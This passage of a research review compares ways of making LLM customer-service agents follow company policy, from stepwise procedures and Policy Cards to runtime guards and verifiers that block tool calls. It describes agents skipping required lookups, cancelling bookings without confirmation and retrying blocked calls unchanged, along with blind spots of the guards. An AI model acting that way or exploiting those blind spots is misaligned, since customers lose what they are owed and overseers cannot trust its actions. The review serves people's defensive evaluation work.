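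These rates are far higher than the near-miss rates IBM's researchers found on the airline tasks, because Cao and colleagues used a much broader definition, which covered forbidden actions but also misquoting the policy, inventing a price and ignoring a customer's stated preference. GPT-5 judged the conversations, including its own. Gated steps would prevent only some of these faults. A gate can require a lookup before a refund, but it won't stop the agent from misdescribing the refund rules.

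### Whether code or a model picks the next step

In JourneyBench, code chose the next step by applying a fixed condition to a tool's response, whereas in the LangGraph comparison, a model chose it by interpreting the conversation. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement.

Small error rates add up over branches as they do over rules. A model that picks the right branch 98% of the time gets six in a row right about 89% of the time. A model with the whole procedure can also misjudge where it is, but it can notice the mistake at the next turn and recover. In a stepwise system, a wrong choice determines which instructions the model sees next, so the error is harder to correct.

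In *STAGE*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly at BMO, a bank that is piloting their system. They kept the flowchart fixed and changed either who picked the next step or how much of the policy the model read at each step. The tasks came from τ²-bench's phone company and the bank's own procedure for disputed card payments. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed in all three attempts.

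| Tasks and model | One agent with the whole policy, no steps | Steps with relevant policy, model picks next | Steps with whole policy, code picks next | Steps with relevant policy, code picks next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.5% | 45.0% | 70.0% | 92.5% |
| Phone company, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 72.5% |
| Card disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.0% | 84.0% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
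| Card disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0% | 34.0% | 16.0% | 90.0% |

Letting the model pick the next step lowered reliability by 12 to 56 points. On the phone company's tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse this way than with no steps at all, as in the LangGraph comparison. But the model here could jump to any step in the flowchart, while the LangGraph agent could choose only among the branches leading from its current step. Letting the model choose should therefore lower reliability less in LangGraph.

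*STAGE* tested only inexpensive models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, its full system cost 5 to 14 times as much per case as the single agent. *COVENANT* (2026) also found that gated steps improved accuracy. When its controller chose the path and checked each step, the success rate rose from 43% to 73% over 3,000 paired runs.

Code is therefore safer for both routing and blocking when a recorded fact determines what should happen. But routing errors can't explain all of the lost accuracy. In the SOP-Bench study, the larger models lost accuracy even though the server released the steps in a fixed order, so no routing was needed.

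### Weak models, and models that skip steps

Another possible explanation is that only weaker models need the steps. In the SOP-Bench study, only Ministral gave clearly more correct answers that also followed the procedure. In JourneyBench, GPT-4o mini improved more than GPT-4o. The LangGraph comparison used a strong model and found no benefit.

The tendency for weaker models to gain more from gated steps has exceptions. Llama 3.3 had the lowest whole-procedure score in JourneyBench but gained the least. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse pattern on SOPBench, a different test from SOP-Bench. On banking tasks, showing agents only the current part of the procedure instead of the whole raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 86.4% to 92.8% but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 75.2% to 48.8%.

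GPT-4o mini therefore gained 21 points from steps in one study and lost 26 in another. In JourneyBench, software moved the agent from step to step. In Yu and colleagues' system, the model had to call a tool itself to open a part of the procedure, return its result or select a branch. That extra work may well explain the loss, but a control experiment casts some doubt on this, because the harm was not statistically clear when GPT-4o mini did the same bookkeeping with the whole procedure in view. The researchers did notice that the model often kept checking things after completing the customer's request.

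Whether added structure helps a model may depend more on the model's habits than on its overall ability. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compared single agents with teams in which a planner asks specialist agents for evidence. The tasks involved answering questions from data, not following a company's procedure. As single agents, GPT-5.5 and Gemini had similar accuracy (21% and 25%). The team structure added 35 points for GPT-5.5, which tended to answer without looking anything up, but less than one point for Gemini, which already looked things up. Across the models that already investigated carefully, the team structure lowered accuracy by 5 points and cost 1.7 times as much as a single agent.

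The SOP-Bench results fit this explanation. Giving agents one step at a time helped most on procedures they had often failed to follow when the whole procedure was in the prompt. On the procedure for detecting traffic spoofing, the share of answers that were right and followed the procedure rose by an average of 40 points across the four models. An organisation whose agent rarely skips a required lookup will probably gain little from gated steps.

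### Losing sight of later steps

Suppose the airline's agent is looking up a booking when the customer asks whether she would get cash or a voucher if she cancelled. A model given only the lookup instructions can't answer. It may also make a poor decision during the lookup because its instructions don't cover what a later step will require.

Schabert and Peters give this as the reason that stepwise delivery did badly on procedures with many branches. The share of answers that were right and followed the procedure fell by an average of 22 points for video classification and by 14 points for one version of a referral-abuse procedure. In a pilot of the customer-service procedure, the stepwise agent reached the conditions for escalating a case before those for calling it resolved, so it escalated cases it should have closed. Putting the resolution conditions first reduced the stepwise agent's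 disadvantage from 14 points to 4. A model that can see the whole procedure can sometimes work around this kind of bad ordering.

Two experiments varied how much the model could see, and neither found much overall harm from showing it less. In *STAGE*, giving the model the whole policy at every step instead of the relevant part lowered reliability by 22.5 to 74 points. But the model also received the facts and decisions recorded so far at each step, and the researchers had chosen which rules each step needed. The result shows that irrelevant policy text can distract an inexpensive model, but it is only weak evidence of what happens when a step lacks something the model needs.

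Yu and colleagues tested the effect of pointing the model to the current step separately from the effect of hiding the other steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 88.2% of 819 tasks when given the whole procedure, 91.0% when given the current part followed by the whole procedure, and 92.9% when given only the current part. Most of the gain therefore came from pointing the model to the current step. The whole gain was on refusal tasks, where the pass rate rose from 86.3% to 93.9%, while the rate on permitted tasks stayed at about 91%.

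The trade-off was larger on the hotel procedures, which were among the longest. The agent that saw only the current part refused correctly more often (96% compared with 87%) but did 7 points worse on requests it should have carried out. An airline that withholds later steps should check that its agent still completes legitimate bookings and refunds, because an average over all tasks could hide the loss.

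### What each score rewards

The studies' methods would also give different results for the same conversation. The table applies them to a conversation with an airline customer who qualifies for a refund. The agent should call `get_reservation_details` once, ask for confirmation, then call `cancel_reservation`.

| What the agent does | JourneyBench's exact sequence | Half of the expected tools | A judge who reads only the conversation |
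|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the procedure | Full score | Pass | High rating |
| Opens the record twice | Zero | Pass | High rating |
| Never opens the record | Zero | Pass | Probably a high rating |

JourneyBench penalises a harmless second lookup as heavily as a skipped one, which favours agents with few tools to choose from, such as the stepwise agent. The tool-coverage measure ignores order. In this case, an agent that cancelled without checking anything would pass, because it would have used one of the two tools, and half is enough. A judge may notice repeated questions and awkward changes of subject, which are typical faults of a stepwise agent, but miss an absent lookup.

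The card-dispute cases in *STAGE* show how much the choice of score can matter. On the longest procedures, the single agent given the whole policy reached the correct outcome, without attempting anything forbidden, in 72% to 77% of runs. When Luo and colleagues also required every prescribed operation, the single agent's success rate was 0% for all three models, while the stepwise system scored 70% to 91% by that stricter standard.

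Scoring can't fully explain the disagreement, because the stepwise system in *STAGE* also did better when the researchers scored only outcomes. The LangGraph result probably reflects several differences, including model routing, a strong model, the lack of tools and a judge who rated the conversation.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

To settle the question, researchers would have to give every version of the agent the same model, wording, tools and simulated customers. They would also have to finish correcting the procedure beforehand, on separate tasks, so that neither design benefits from the corrections. They could then vary the following separately:

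- what the model reads: the whole procedure, the whole procedure with the current step marked, or the current step alone
- who picks the next step: the model, the model choosing only among permitted branches, or code
- whether the software blocks tools that belong to other steps.

*STAGE* comes closest to answering this question, but it did not restrict the model to permitted branches or test a leading model. Zhang and colleagues kept the model and tasks the same and varied how strongly the software intervened, but every agent in their main comparison could read the whole plan, so the results don't show the effect of hiding it.

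The test should include conversations where tools fail or details are missing as well as smooth ones, since JourneyBench found almost no difference between the two approaches for GPT-4o when nothing went wrong. It should score each conversation on the final result, whether the agent followed the required steps in order, and how well it treated the customer. The models tested should range from small ones to the strongest available, which none of these studies used.

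It would also have to be large. With 200 separate conversations per design and a failure rate near 10%, chance can move the measured difference by about six points in either direction. That sample is large enough to detect most of the gaps in the LangGraph comparison, but not the 2.5 points that DeepSeek V3.2 lost on SOP-Bench. Schabert and Peters needed almost 1,900 trials per model and design to detect a loss of that size.

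## Does it matter in what form the policy document is supplied?

Someone has to decide what form the policy should take, whether the agent receives a procedure in steps or all at once. An airline, for example, has four main options for its cancellation rules.

| Form | What the model has when a customer asks to cancel | How the airline changes a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The whole policy, in the system prompt | Edits the text |
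| Retrieval | The passages that the agent's searches have returned | Edits every document that contains the rule |
| Structured rewrite | The same rules in stricter wording or a fixed format | Edits the rule and checks the format |
| Training | A policy number, with the rules stored in the model's own parameters | Trains the model again |

None of the studies below compares all four on the same tasks, so the evidence comes from separate experiments.

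### Full text or search

Pasting the full policy into the prompt works best when the policy is short. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts τ-bench's policies at about 1,000 tokens but says that policy prompts in real businesses can already reach about 50,000.

Besides length, nested conditions make a policy harder to follow. Liu and colleagues generated artificial policies and varied how many levels of conditions the rules contained. An airline rule with three levels might depend on whether the ticket is economy, then on whether the customer has insurance, then on why she is cancelling. With five kinds of task in the policy, going from one level to three cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 82% to 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 75% to 6%. Increasing the number of tasks from three to twelve, with one level of conditions,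 lowered success rates less.

A bank's rules may be far too long to paste into the prompt. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) report in *τ-Knowledge* that the 698 documents in Sierra's banking test contain about 195,000 tokens, and that a typical task requires information from 18.6 of them. The agent can call 51 of its tools only after searching the documents and reading one that names the tool.

The researchers compared several ways of searching, and the table gives the success rate on 97 tasks. Search by meaning finds documents whose content resembles the query, even if the words differ. With shell commands, the agent explores the documents as files. In the first column of results, the agent did not have to search because the researchers supplied exactly the documents it needed.

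| Model | Right documents supplied | Search by meaning | Keyword search | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 24.7% | 24.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 19.6% | 17.8% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 12.9% | 13.7% | 15.7% |

When the researchers put all 698 documents in the prompt, the best models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded on only about 12% of tasks. Those prompts included every document the agent needed, so the irrelevant text must account for most of the drop from about 33%. GPT-5.2 did clearly better when it searched the documents than when they were all pasted into the prompt, but searching made little difference for Gemini 3 Pro. The experiment doesn't show at what length a company should switch from pasting to searching.

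Newer models do better, but the first column shows that agents can find the right documents and still fail. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a charge and also raise her credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, so the order matters, but many agents handled the requests in the order she made them.

### How a missed exception leads to a confident violation

In τ-bench's airline policy, travel insurance covers a cancellation only for health or weather reasons. Suppose the airline splits this policy into help articles. One says customers can cancel an economy ticket if they have insurance, and another lists the reasons the insurance covers.

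A customer who bought an insured ticket three days ago wants to cancel because her plans have changed. The agent searches for the rules on cancelling economy tickets and finds only the first article. It opens her record, sees that she has insurance, asks her to confirm, and cancels the ticket. This breaks the policy, even though the agent took every step the article requires and can quote the rule it followed.

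The agent had no obvious reason to search again, because the rule it found looked complete. The customer is also unlikely to report a refund she wasn't owed. She would probably have objected if the agent had missed an article entitling her to a refund and refused her. An airline that relies on complaints to find errors will therefore tend to miss improper refunds.

Agents often miss relevant documents. Using the same search tool, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the documents it needed, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28%. If an agent had a 57% chance of finding each article, and the two chances were independent, it would find the rule but miss the exception with probability

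0.57 × 0.43 ≈ 0.25.

This is only a rough guide, because a search that finds one article on cancellations will often find related ones too.

One of Shi and colleagues' tasks could cause a similar mistake. A customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but given her transaction history, the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it. An agent that looks up only how to freeze a card would do as she asked and fail the task.

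The researchers used language models to explain the failed conversations and attributed about 23% of them to inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed she meant credit cards and recommended several without checking the bonuses for other accounts.

More searching does not necessarily help. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), a later update on the same test, GPT-5.5 made about half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2 (9.1 versus 19.4) and succeeded more often. The weakest agents searched once at the start, while the strongest searched again whenever the customer mentioned something new. Shi and colleagues also tried changing the number of documents returned per search and re-ranking the results, but neither produced a significant improvement.

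An airline could keep each exception in the same passage as its rule, so that one search finds both. It could also require a search for exceptions just before any state-changing call. The τ-Knowledge experiments did not test either measure.

### Rewriting the procedure in stricter language

Vague wording can cause an agent to make mistakes even when it has the right text. Before their main comparison of stepwise and whole-procedure agents, Schabert and Peters ran 8,618 trials with DeepSeek V3.2 to test whether it would help to rewrite the SOP-Bench procedures using the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY. They used these words as defined in RFC 2119, a 1997 document that defines requirement levels for internet standards.

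The rewrite also named the exact tool and parameters for each step, gave thresholds for decisions, and explained what to do in unusual cases. An airline's original procedure might say "Make sure the ticket qualifies before cancelling." A rewritten version could say:

- You MUST call `get_reservation_details` with the booking number.
- If the booking is more than 24 hours old, the airline has not cancelled the flight, the cabin is economy and the record shows no insurance, you MUST NOT call `cancel_reservation`.
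- If the customer does not know the booking number, you MUST look it up in her profile.

The table gives average accuracy over 12 procedures. An agent counts as following a procedure if it called at least half of the expected tools, as in the main study.

| What the agent received | Right answers | Right answers, having followed the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 60.8% | 60.6% |
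| Original procedure and a list of tool details | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Rewritten procedure | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Rewritten procedure, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% |

Adding the keywords alone made almost no difference in early trials, and the same was true of the list of tool details. The improvement must have come from the rest of the rewrite, but Schabert and Peters did not test the tool instructions, thresholds and unusual cases separately. Some of the improvement may also have come from the wrong tool names and faulty branches they fixed in four of the rewritten procedures during pilot runs.

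About four of the 22 points came from right answers that the agent reached without following the procedure. These rose from 0.3% to 5.1% of all right answers. With exact thresholds in the text, the model could sometimes work out the answer from the task data without calling the tools. More precise rules could also make such near-misses more common at an airline, so checking that the agent did the lookup becomes more important.

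### Policy Cards

A company can also put its policy into a fixed structure that software can read. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a JSON format for this, with ten sections in each card.

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| `meta` | The card's name, version, owner and dates |
| `scope` | The application, the people involved and the jurisdictions |
| `applicable_policies` | The laws and company policies that apply |
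| `controls` | Rules on what the agent may do, and any exceptions |
| `obligations` | Actions that must always happen in stated circumstances, such as recording consent |
| `monitoring` | What to log, how long to keep it, and which warning signs to look for |
| `kpis_thresholds` | Performance targets, and breaches serious enough to count as automatic failures |
| `change_management` | How to approve changes and undo them |
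| `assurance_mapping` | Links to governance frameworks such as the EU AI Act |
| `references` | Related documents |

Each rule in `controls` has five parts: a subject (who is acting), an action, a resource (what the action affects), a condition and an effect. The effect must be `allow`, `deny` or `require_escalation`, which means passing the case to a person.

A short card for the airline might contain the entries below. In all three rules, the subject is the agent, the action is `cancel_reservation` and the resource is the reservation. Under τ-bench's policy, customers can always cancel business tickets, and the agent must transfer anyone who has already flown part of the trip.

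| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | `1.0.0` |
| Rule `AR-CANCEL-ALLOW` | `flown == false AND confirmed == true AND (hours_since_booking <= 24 OR airline_cancelled == true OR cabin == 'business' OR (insured == true AND reason_covered == true))` → `allow` |
| Rule `AR-CANCEL-DENY` | `flown == false AND (confirmed == false OR (hours_since_booking > 24 AND airline_cancelled == false AND cabin != 'business' AND (insured == false OR reason_covered == false)))` → `deny` |
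| Rule `AR-CANCEL-ESCALATE` | `flown == true` → `require_escalation` |
| Exception | Allow cancellations of uninsured tickets to an airport closed by a storm, for `48h`, with the approver's ID and the reason |
| Obligation | Record the customer's confirmation |
| Logged fields | Rule ID, booking number, confirmation, time |

The customer with the uninsured, three-day-old economy ticket falls under the deny rule, whether or not she confirms. The storm exception has a time limit because Mavračić requires every exception to have one, along with an approver and a justification. In his example for a medical triage assistant, remote clinics can override a rule for 12 hours, but only with two people's approval and a callback reference.

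A program called a validator checks the card before anyone uses it. It rejects a card with a missing section, a badly written date, or an effect such as `refuse` that is not on the permitted list. It also catches some inconsistencies, such as an expiry date before the start date, or logs that the company would delete before the next review.

The validator can't check whether a rule is correct. In the schema excerpt Mavračić prints, the condition can be any text. If someone typed `>= 24` instead of `<= 24` in the allow rule, the card would still be valid, but the rule would cover the three-day-old ticket. A card without `reason_covered` would also pass, and would allow an improper refund for every insured customer whose plans had changed.

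The listed checks also don't look for gaps or conflicts between rules. None of the three payment rules in Mavračić's banking example covers a routine £500 payment to someone the customer has never paid before, because the allow rule excludes new payees and the escalation rule for new payees starts at £1,000. A small, otherwise low-risk payment from an unexpected location meets the conditions for both `allow` and `require_escalation`. The full card may have other rules that settle these cases, but a company could not rely on the validator to confirm this.

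An airline can look for such errors by running the card on sample bookings. Mavračić suggests a similar test with synthetic data. The expected answers should come from the original policy, because answers based on the card would repeat its mistakes.

Mavračić presents the card format, the validator and some examples, but does not measure whether cards change how agents behave or compare a card with the same policy in prose. If the model only reads the card, the card is one more text in the prompt, and Eliav tested lists, tables and prose and found no format that was reliably best. The stronger reason to use a card is that separate software can apply its rules to each proposed action.

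### Training the policy into the model

Training can remove most of the policy from the prompt. Liu and colleagues gave each policy an identifier, such as `#Policy-1356X`, and trained the model to apply the rules whenever it received that identifier. In use, another system would have to pick the right policy for each request. The training has four stages:

1. A language model sorts the policy's clauses into facts (a refund takes five to seven business days), rules of behaviour (ask for confirmation), simple conditions and complex conditions.
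2. It writes practice material to suit each type. All clauses get paraphrases, questions and answers. Rules of behaviour also get examples of good conduct, and conditions get thousands of worked scenarios, such as calculating the baggage fee for a particular passenger.
3. The model trains on this material by predicting each next token, as in its original training.
4. It then trains on between 1,000 and 30,000 complete tasks, with the correct reasoning and tool calls.

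The table gives success rates on artificial policies with five tasks and three levels of conditions, using 30,000 complete tasks for training.

| Model | Policy in the prompt, no training | Trained on complete tasks only | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 52% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53% | 36% | 47% |

Training greatly improved the model that could barely use the written policy, but the more capable Qwen3-32B did slightly worse after training than with the policy in its prompt. The paper's headline gains for Qwen3-32B, of up to 41 and 22 points, are relative to training on complete tasks alone, not to putting the policy in the prompt.

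Liu and colleagues cut the length of the input by up to 97.3% on these artificial policies. On τ-bench's shop tasks they cut it by 34.8%, and Qwen3-32B's success rate was 28.7%, compared with 27.0% with the policy in its prompt. That is a difference of two tasks out of 115, from a single run. The researchers also simplified the test by putting the customer's whole request in one message.

A trained agent may apply a rule without being able to explain it. With the policy in its prompt and no training, Qwen3-32B scored 76% on questions about the policy. After training with 1,000 complete tasks, it scored 59%, and after training with 30,000, it scored 13%, even though it had become better at the tasks. This is a serious weakness for an airline, because a customer who is refused a refund will want to know which rule applies.

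### When the policy changes

If the airline shortens its cancellation window from 24 hours to 12, it can edit the system prompt and the next conversation will use the new text. Updating a trained model is much harder. Liu and colleagues gave the trained Qwen3-32B a completely different policy in its prompt, and it succeeded on only 5% to 8% of tasks, compared with 53% for the untrained model. When the prompt listed only the changes to the policy, the trained model succeeded on 9% to 25%. An airline therefore can't rely on the prompt to correct a trained model, and would have to train it again.

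When a policy changes, a developer could train the model on the new version under a new identifier. Liu and colleagues trained one model on four policies at once with almost no loss of accuracy, but these were separate policies. A model might more easily confuse two versions of one policy that differ only in a time limit.

Changes to a written policy are easier to track. Each Policy Card has a version number, and ordinary file-comparison software can show which condition changed. Mavračić recommends storing the version number with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that will no longer match if the file is altered. Every change would create a new version that needs approval. If the airline also logs the version with each cancellation, it can later judge the agent's decision by the rules that applied that day.

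With retrieval, the main danger is that the agent finds an outdated copy of a rule. The 24-hour rule might appear in an article on cancellations, an FAQ and a page about economy fares. If an editor updates only two of them, the agent's answer will depend on which one it retrieves.

Shi and colleagues reduced this risk when they built their test. They kept the bank's products and policies in one structured database, had language models write the articles from it, and regenerated the affected articles when an entry changed. A company could do the same with its own policy, but it would need to check the new articles for exceptions the model left out.

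## Can a policy document be turned into checks that run before each action?

A guard checks each proposed call against the policy before the call runs. Programmers can write guards by hand, but a company with many rules that change often would prefer to generate them from the policy document.

### How ToolGuard builds its guards

ToolGuard, which Zwerdling and colleagues developed at IBM, does most of its work before the agent is deployed. A language model lists the policy rules that apply to each tool. It then looks for rules it missed, splits long ones into smaller parts, and sets aside any that a guard could not check before the tool call. For each remaining rule, it cites the supporting passage and writes example requests that comply and others that don't. An expert can then review the list in an interface that shows which parts of the policy no rule covers.

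Next, a model turns the made-up requests into tests and writes a function for each rule. It repairs the code until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. When the agent proposes a state-changing call, the guard for that tool runs all its functions. If one finds a violation, the guard stops the call and gives the agent an explanation so the agent can change its plan.

Both steps introduce errors. GPT-4o found 77% of the policy passages that the researchers assigned to each tool by hand. Guards that GPT-4.1 wrote from GPT-4o's list passed 75% of the researchers' tests on average, compared with 82% for guards written from the hand-made list. The missed passages matter most because it is easier for a reviewer to correct a bad rule than to notice that one is missing.

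Zwerdling and colleagues tried the guards on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The agent's success rate rose from 45% to 69%, and its pass^10 from 0.23 to 0.50. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised pass^10 only to 0.27. None of the 22 tasks involved a legitimate request, so the experiment could not measure how often the guards would block one.

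### The cancellation check in code

A guard for `cancel_reservation` might work like this, using the airline rules from τ²-bench:

```
check_cancellation(reservation_id):
    booking = get_reservation_details(reservation_id)

    if the customer has flown any part of the trip:
        BLOCK "Transfer the customer to a person."

    if the booking is no more than 24 hours old:   ALLOW
    if the airline cancelled the flight:           ALLOW
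    if the cabin is business:                      ALLOW

    if the booking has insurance:
        reason = ???
        if reason is health or weather:            ALLOW

    BLOCK "This ticket does not qualify."
```

The call's only argument is the booking number. The guard looks up the rest, so a customer cannot affect the result by lying about when she booked. For the uninsured, three-day-old economy ticket, the check reaches the last line, and the guard blocks the cancellation.

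An insured ticket of the same age is harder to check because the customer's reason for cancelling appears only in her conversation with the agent, not in the tool call or the booking record.

### Why the call cannot show that the customer agreed

Checking for confirmation has the same problem. Suppose two customers have tickets that qualify for cancellation, and the agent asks each whether to go ahead. One writes "Yes, cancel it," and the other writes "Let me ask my husband first," but the agent cancels both tickets. The two calls are identical apart from the booking number. A guard that reads only the call and the database has to treat them alike, so it will either block the cancellation the first customer approved or allow the one the second customer didn't.

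Adding a `confirmed` argument to the call would not help, because the model would fill it in itself.

Kang and colleagues derive how much accuracy a guard loses this way. Let p be the probability that a call complies with the policy, given the whole conversation. A guard that sees only the call can do no better than use the average of p over all the conversations that lead to that call. Measured by squared error, this adds at least

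E[Var(p | call)]

to the error of a guard that reads everything. Say that 90% of customers have agreed by the time the agent sends the cancellation, and that nothing else is in doubt. Then p is 1 in nine conversations out of ten and 0 in the other, and the added error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In practice, the guard can allow every call and be wrong 10% of the time, or block every call and be wrong 90% of the time. More elaborate code cannot improve on this without more information.

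Kang and colleagues count 43 requirements in the airline's policy, of which 29 are procedural and cannot be checked from the call's arguments alone. A guard that can query the database can also check ten of those 29, which need only a lookup. The other 19, or 44% of the total, depend at least partly on the conversation. ToolGuard's design allows guards to read the chat history, but Kang and colleagues report that the guards it generates do not receive it.

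### Solvers, event histories and proofs

Some systems write the rules in formal logic instead of ordinary code. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, use a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. A model helps people translate the policy into constraints, and the solver checks each proposed call against them. The cancellation rule would look roughly like this:

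cancel → not flown AND (hours ≤ 24 OR airline cancelled OR business OR (insured AND reason covered))

The solver's verdict follows from the constraints and the values it receives. It still needs to get "reason covered" from somewhere.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that checks actions against the history of events. FORGE records each message, tool call and tool response, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it. Its rules are written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. A rule can therefore require that the agent looked up a particular booking before trying to cancel it.

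FORGE guarantees that an action the rules deny will never run, provided the software intercepts every relevant action and records events accurately. It does not guarantee that the rules were translated correctly from the written policy. The airline rules, for example, accept a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, for any reservation. A customer who agreed to an extra bag could then have her ticket cancelled without being asked, if the ticket qualified for cancellation.

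According to Kang and colleagues, the published airline rules also use keyword searches to interpret a customer's messages, so unexpected wording can make them fail. *Soteria* (2026), which expresses 24 airline rules as logical formulas, likewise tests whether one piece of text contains another.

With FORGE added, pass^4 on the airline tasks rose from 64% to 72% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 34% to 62% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 76% to 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Chance explains part of these changes, since Gemini's whole drop and 8 of the 28 points GPT-5.2 gained came from tasks where FORGE had blocked nothing.

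A proof can also rule out code that doesn't match its specification. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a formal specification of each rule, then writes code in the language Lean with a proof that the code matches the specification. The proof can't catch a mistake in the specification itself, such as 48 hours instead of 24. *LEANGUARD* (2026) also uses Lean. Its policies for the airline, shop and phone company contain 45 rules in 583 lines, which a model drafted and people corrected by hand. The rules cover only the parts of each policy that software can enforce on tool calls.

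| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code (ToolGuard) | The same call and the same data always get the same verdict | The model found every rule, and the code applies each one correctly |
| Solver | The verdict follows from the constraints | The constraints match the policy, and the values are accurate |
| Event history (FORGE) | An action that the rules deny never runs | The rules match the policy, and the software intercepts every relevant action and records events accurately |
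| Proof (*interwhen*) | The code matches its specification | The specification matches the policy, and the inputs are accurate |

### PolicyGuard: a verifier that reads the conversation

PolicyGuard (Kang et al., June 2026) runs a verifier whenever the agent proposes a tool call that would change state. The verifier is a second model call that judges whether the agent has met the policy's requirements. It reads the proposed call, the conversation so far (including tool responses), the full policy, and a checklist for that tool, which a model generated from the policy beforehand.

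The verifier marks each item on the checklist as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. Its instructions are to give tool responses priority over anything the customer claims. When it blocks a call, it writes the agent a short message about what is missing. For the customer who wants to ask her husband, the message might be to wait for a clear yes before cancelling. ToolGuard's explanations, by contrast, are fixed in advance and cannot refer to the conversation.

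Kang and colleagues compared the two systems on the 50 airline tasks, with four attempts at each. The agent always had the policy in its system prompt, and PolicyGuard's verifier used the same model as the agent. The table gives pass^4.

| Agent | Tasks | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | All 50 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| | 24 refusal tasks | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
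| | 26 permitted tasks | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 50 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| | 24 refusal tasks | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 26 permitted tasks | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All 50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| | 24 refusal tasks | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| | 26 permitted tasks | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

ToolGuard made all three models better at refusing forbidden requests, but it made two of them much worse at handling legitimate ones. It blocked 71% to 79% of the state-changing calls they attempted, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. Agents blocked by ToolGuard often retried without fixing the problem. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36% of the changes that went through on permitted tasks under ToolGuard were made without a required lookup, compared with 15% without a guard and 4% with PolicyGuard.

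### How certain the gains are

PolicyGuard's 12-point gains for GPT 5.4 and Gemini amount to six tasks each. The 95% interval runs from 2 to 24 points for GPT 5.4 and from 0 to 26 for Gemini. Claude Sonnet's gain was only three tasks, so the researchers ran four more attempts per task. Sonnet's average success rate over all eight attempts rose by 4 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 7.5.

Kang and colleagues also pooled the three models, counting only the tasks where the results with and without PolicyGuard differed. PolicyGuard alone passed 20 of these, and the unguarded agent alone passed 5. If the verifier made no difference, the split should be about even, and the test statistic is

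Z = (20 − 5) / √(20 + 5) = 3.

A gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. That figure is somewhat too low, because the calculation counts the same 50 tasks as new evidence for each model. The gain came almost entirely from refusals, where the split was 13 to 0. The split on permitted tasks was 7 to 5, which is no clear difference.

PolicyGuard's lead over ToolGuard was clear for Claude Sonnet and Gemini but not for GPT 5.4, where the interval ran from −4 to +16 points. In the shop and phone company domains, GPT 5.4 passed only one more of the 114 tasks with PolicyGuard than it did alone. Most of the evidence that the verifier helps therefore comes from improper requests to an airline.

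Part of the benefit could come from making the model think again. To test this, GPT 5.4 was made to review its own calls using the same policy and checklist. Its pass^4 rose from 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 0.58 with the separate verifier. This suggests that the verifier's independence helps, though the difference is only four tasks.

### What the verifier needs to read

When the verifier could not read the dialogue, none of 104 attempts at permitted tasks succeeded, compared with 26% when it could. In this test GPT 5.4 had the policy but no checklist, and the verifier could see earlier tool calls and responses but not what the customer and agent had written. It blocked nearly everything because it could not see whether the customer had agreed. The success rate on refusal tasks rose from 96% to 99%.

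Removing the policy text did less damage. With only the conversation and checklist, the verifier blocked 60% of calls instead of 44%, and success on permitted tasks fell from 44% to 29%. It still got every refusal right. The full policy helps the verifier recognise when a checklist item does not apply. However, this version also changed the instructions so that a single unmet item forced a block, which probably accounts for some of the extra blocking.

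### Code or a model as the judge

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran both kinds of check with the same agent, Gemma 4 26B. In their system, a model translates the policy into rules (ten for the airline), which code then applies. The code takes its facts only from tool responses and the customer's messages, never from the agent's claims. They also built their own version of PolicyGuard's verifier. They ran each set-up on 250 airline conversations.

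| Measure | No check | Code | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| pass^5 | 20.0% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Model calls made for checking | 0 | 0 | 347 |
| Average time per conversation | 20.1 s | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |

The differences in success between the code and the verifier could easily be due to chance. Code was far faster, taking about three millionths of a second per decision. The verifier's success depended heavily on the model it used. When Yu and colleagues switched to one that ran on their own machines, pass^5 fell to 16%, slightly below the score of the agent with no check. This matters for a company that cannot send its customers' conversations to an outside provider.

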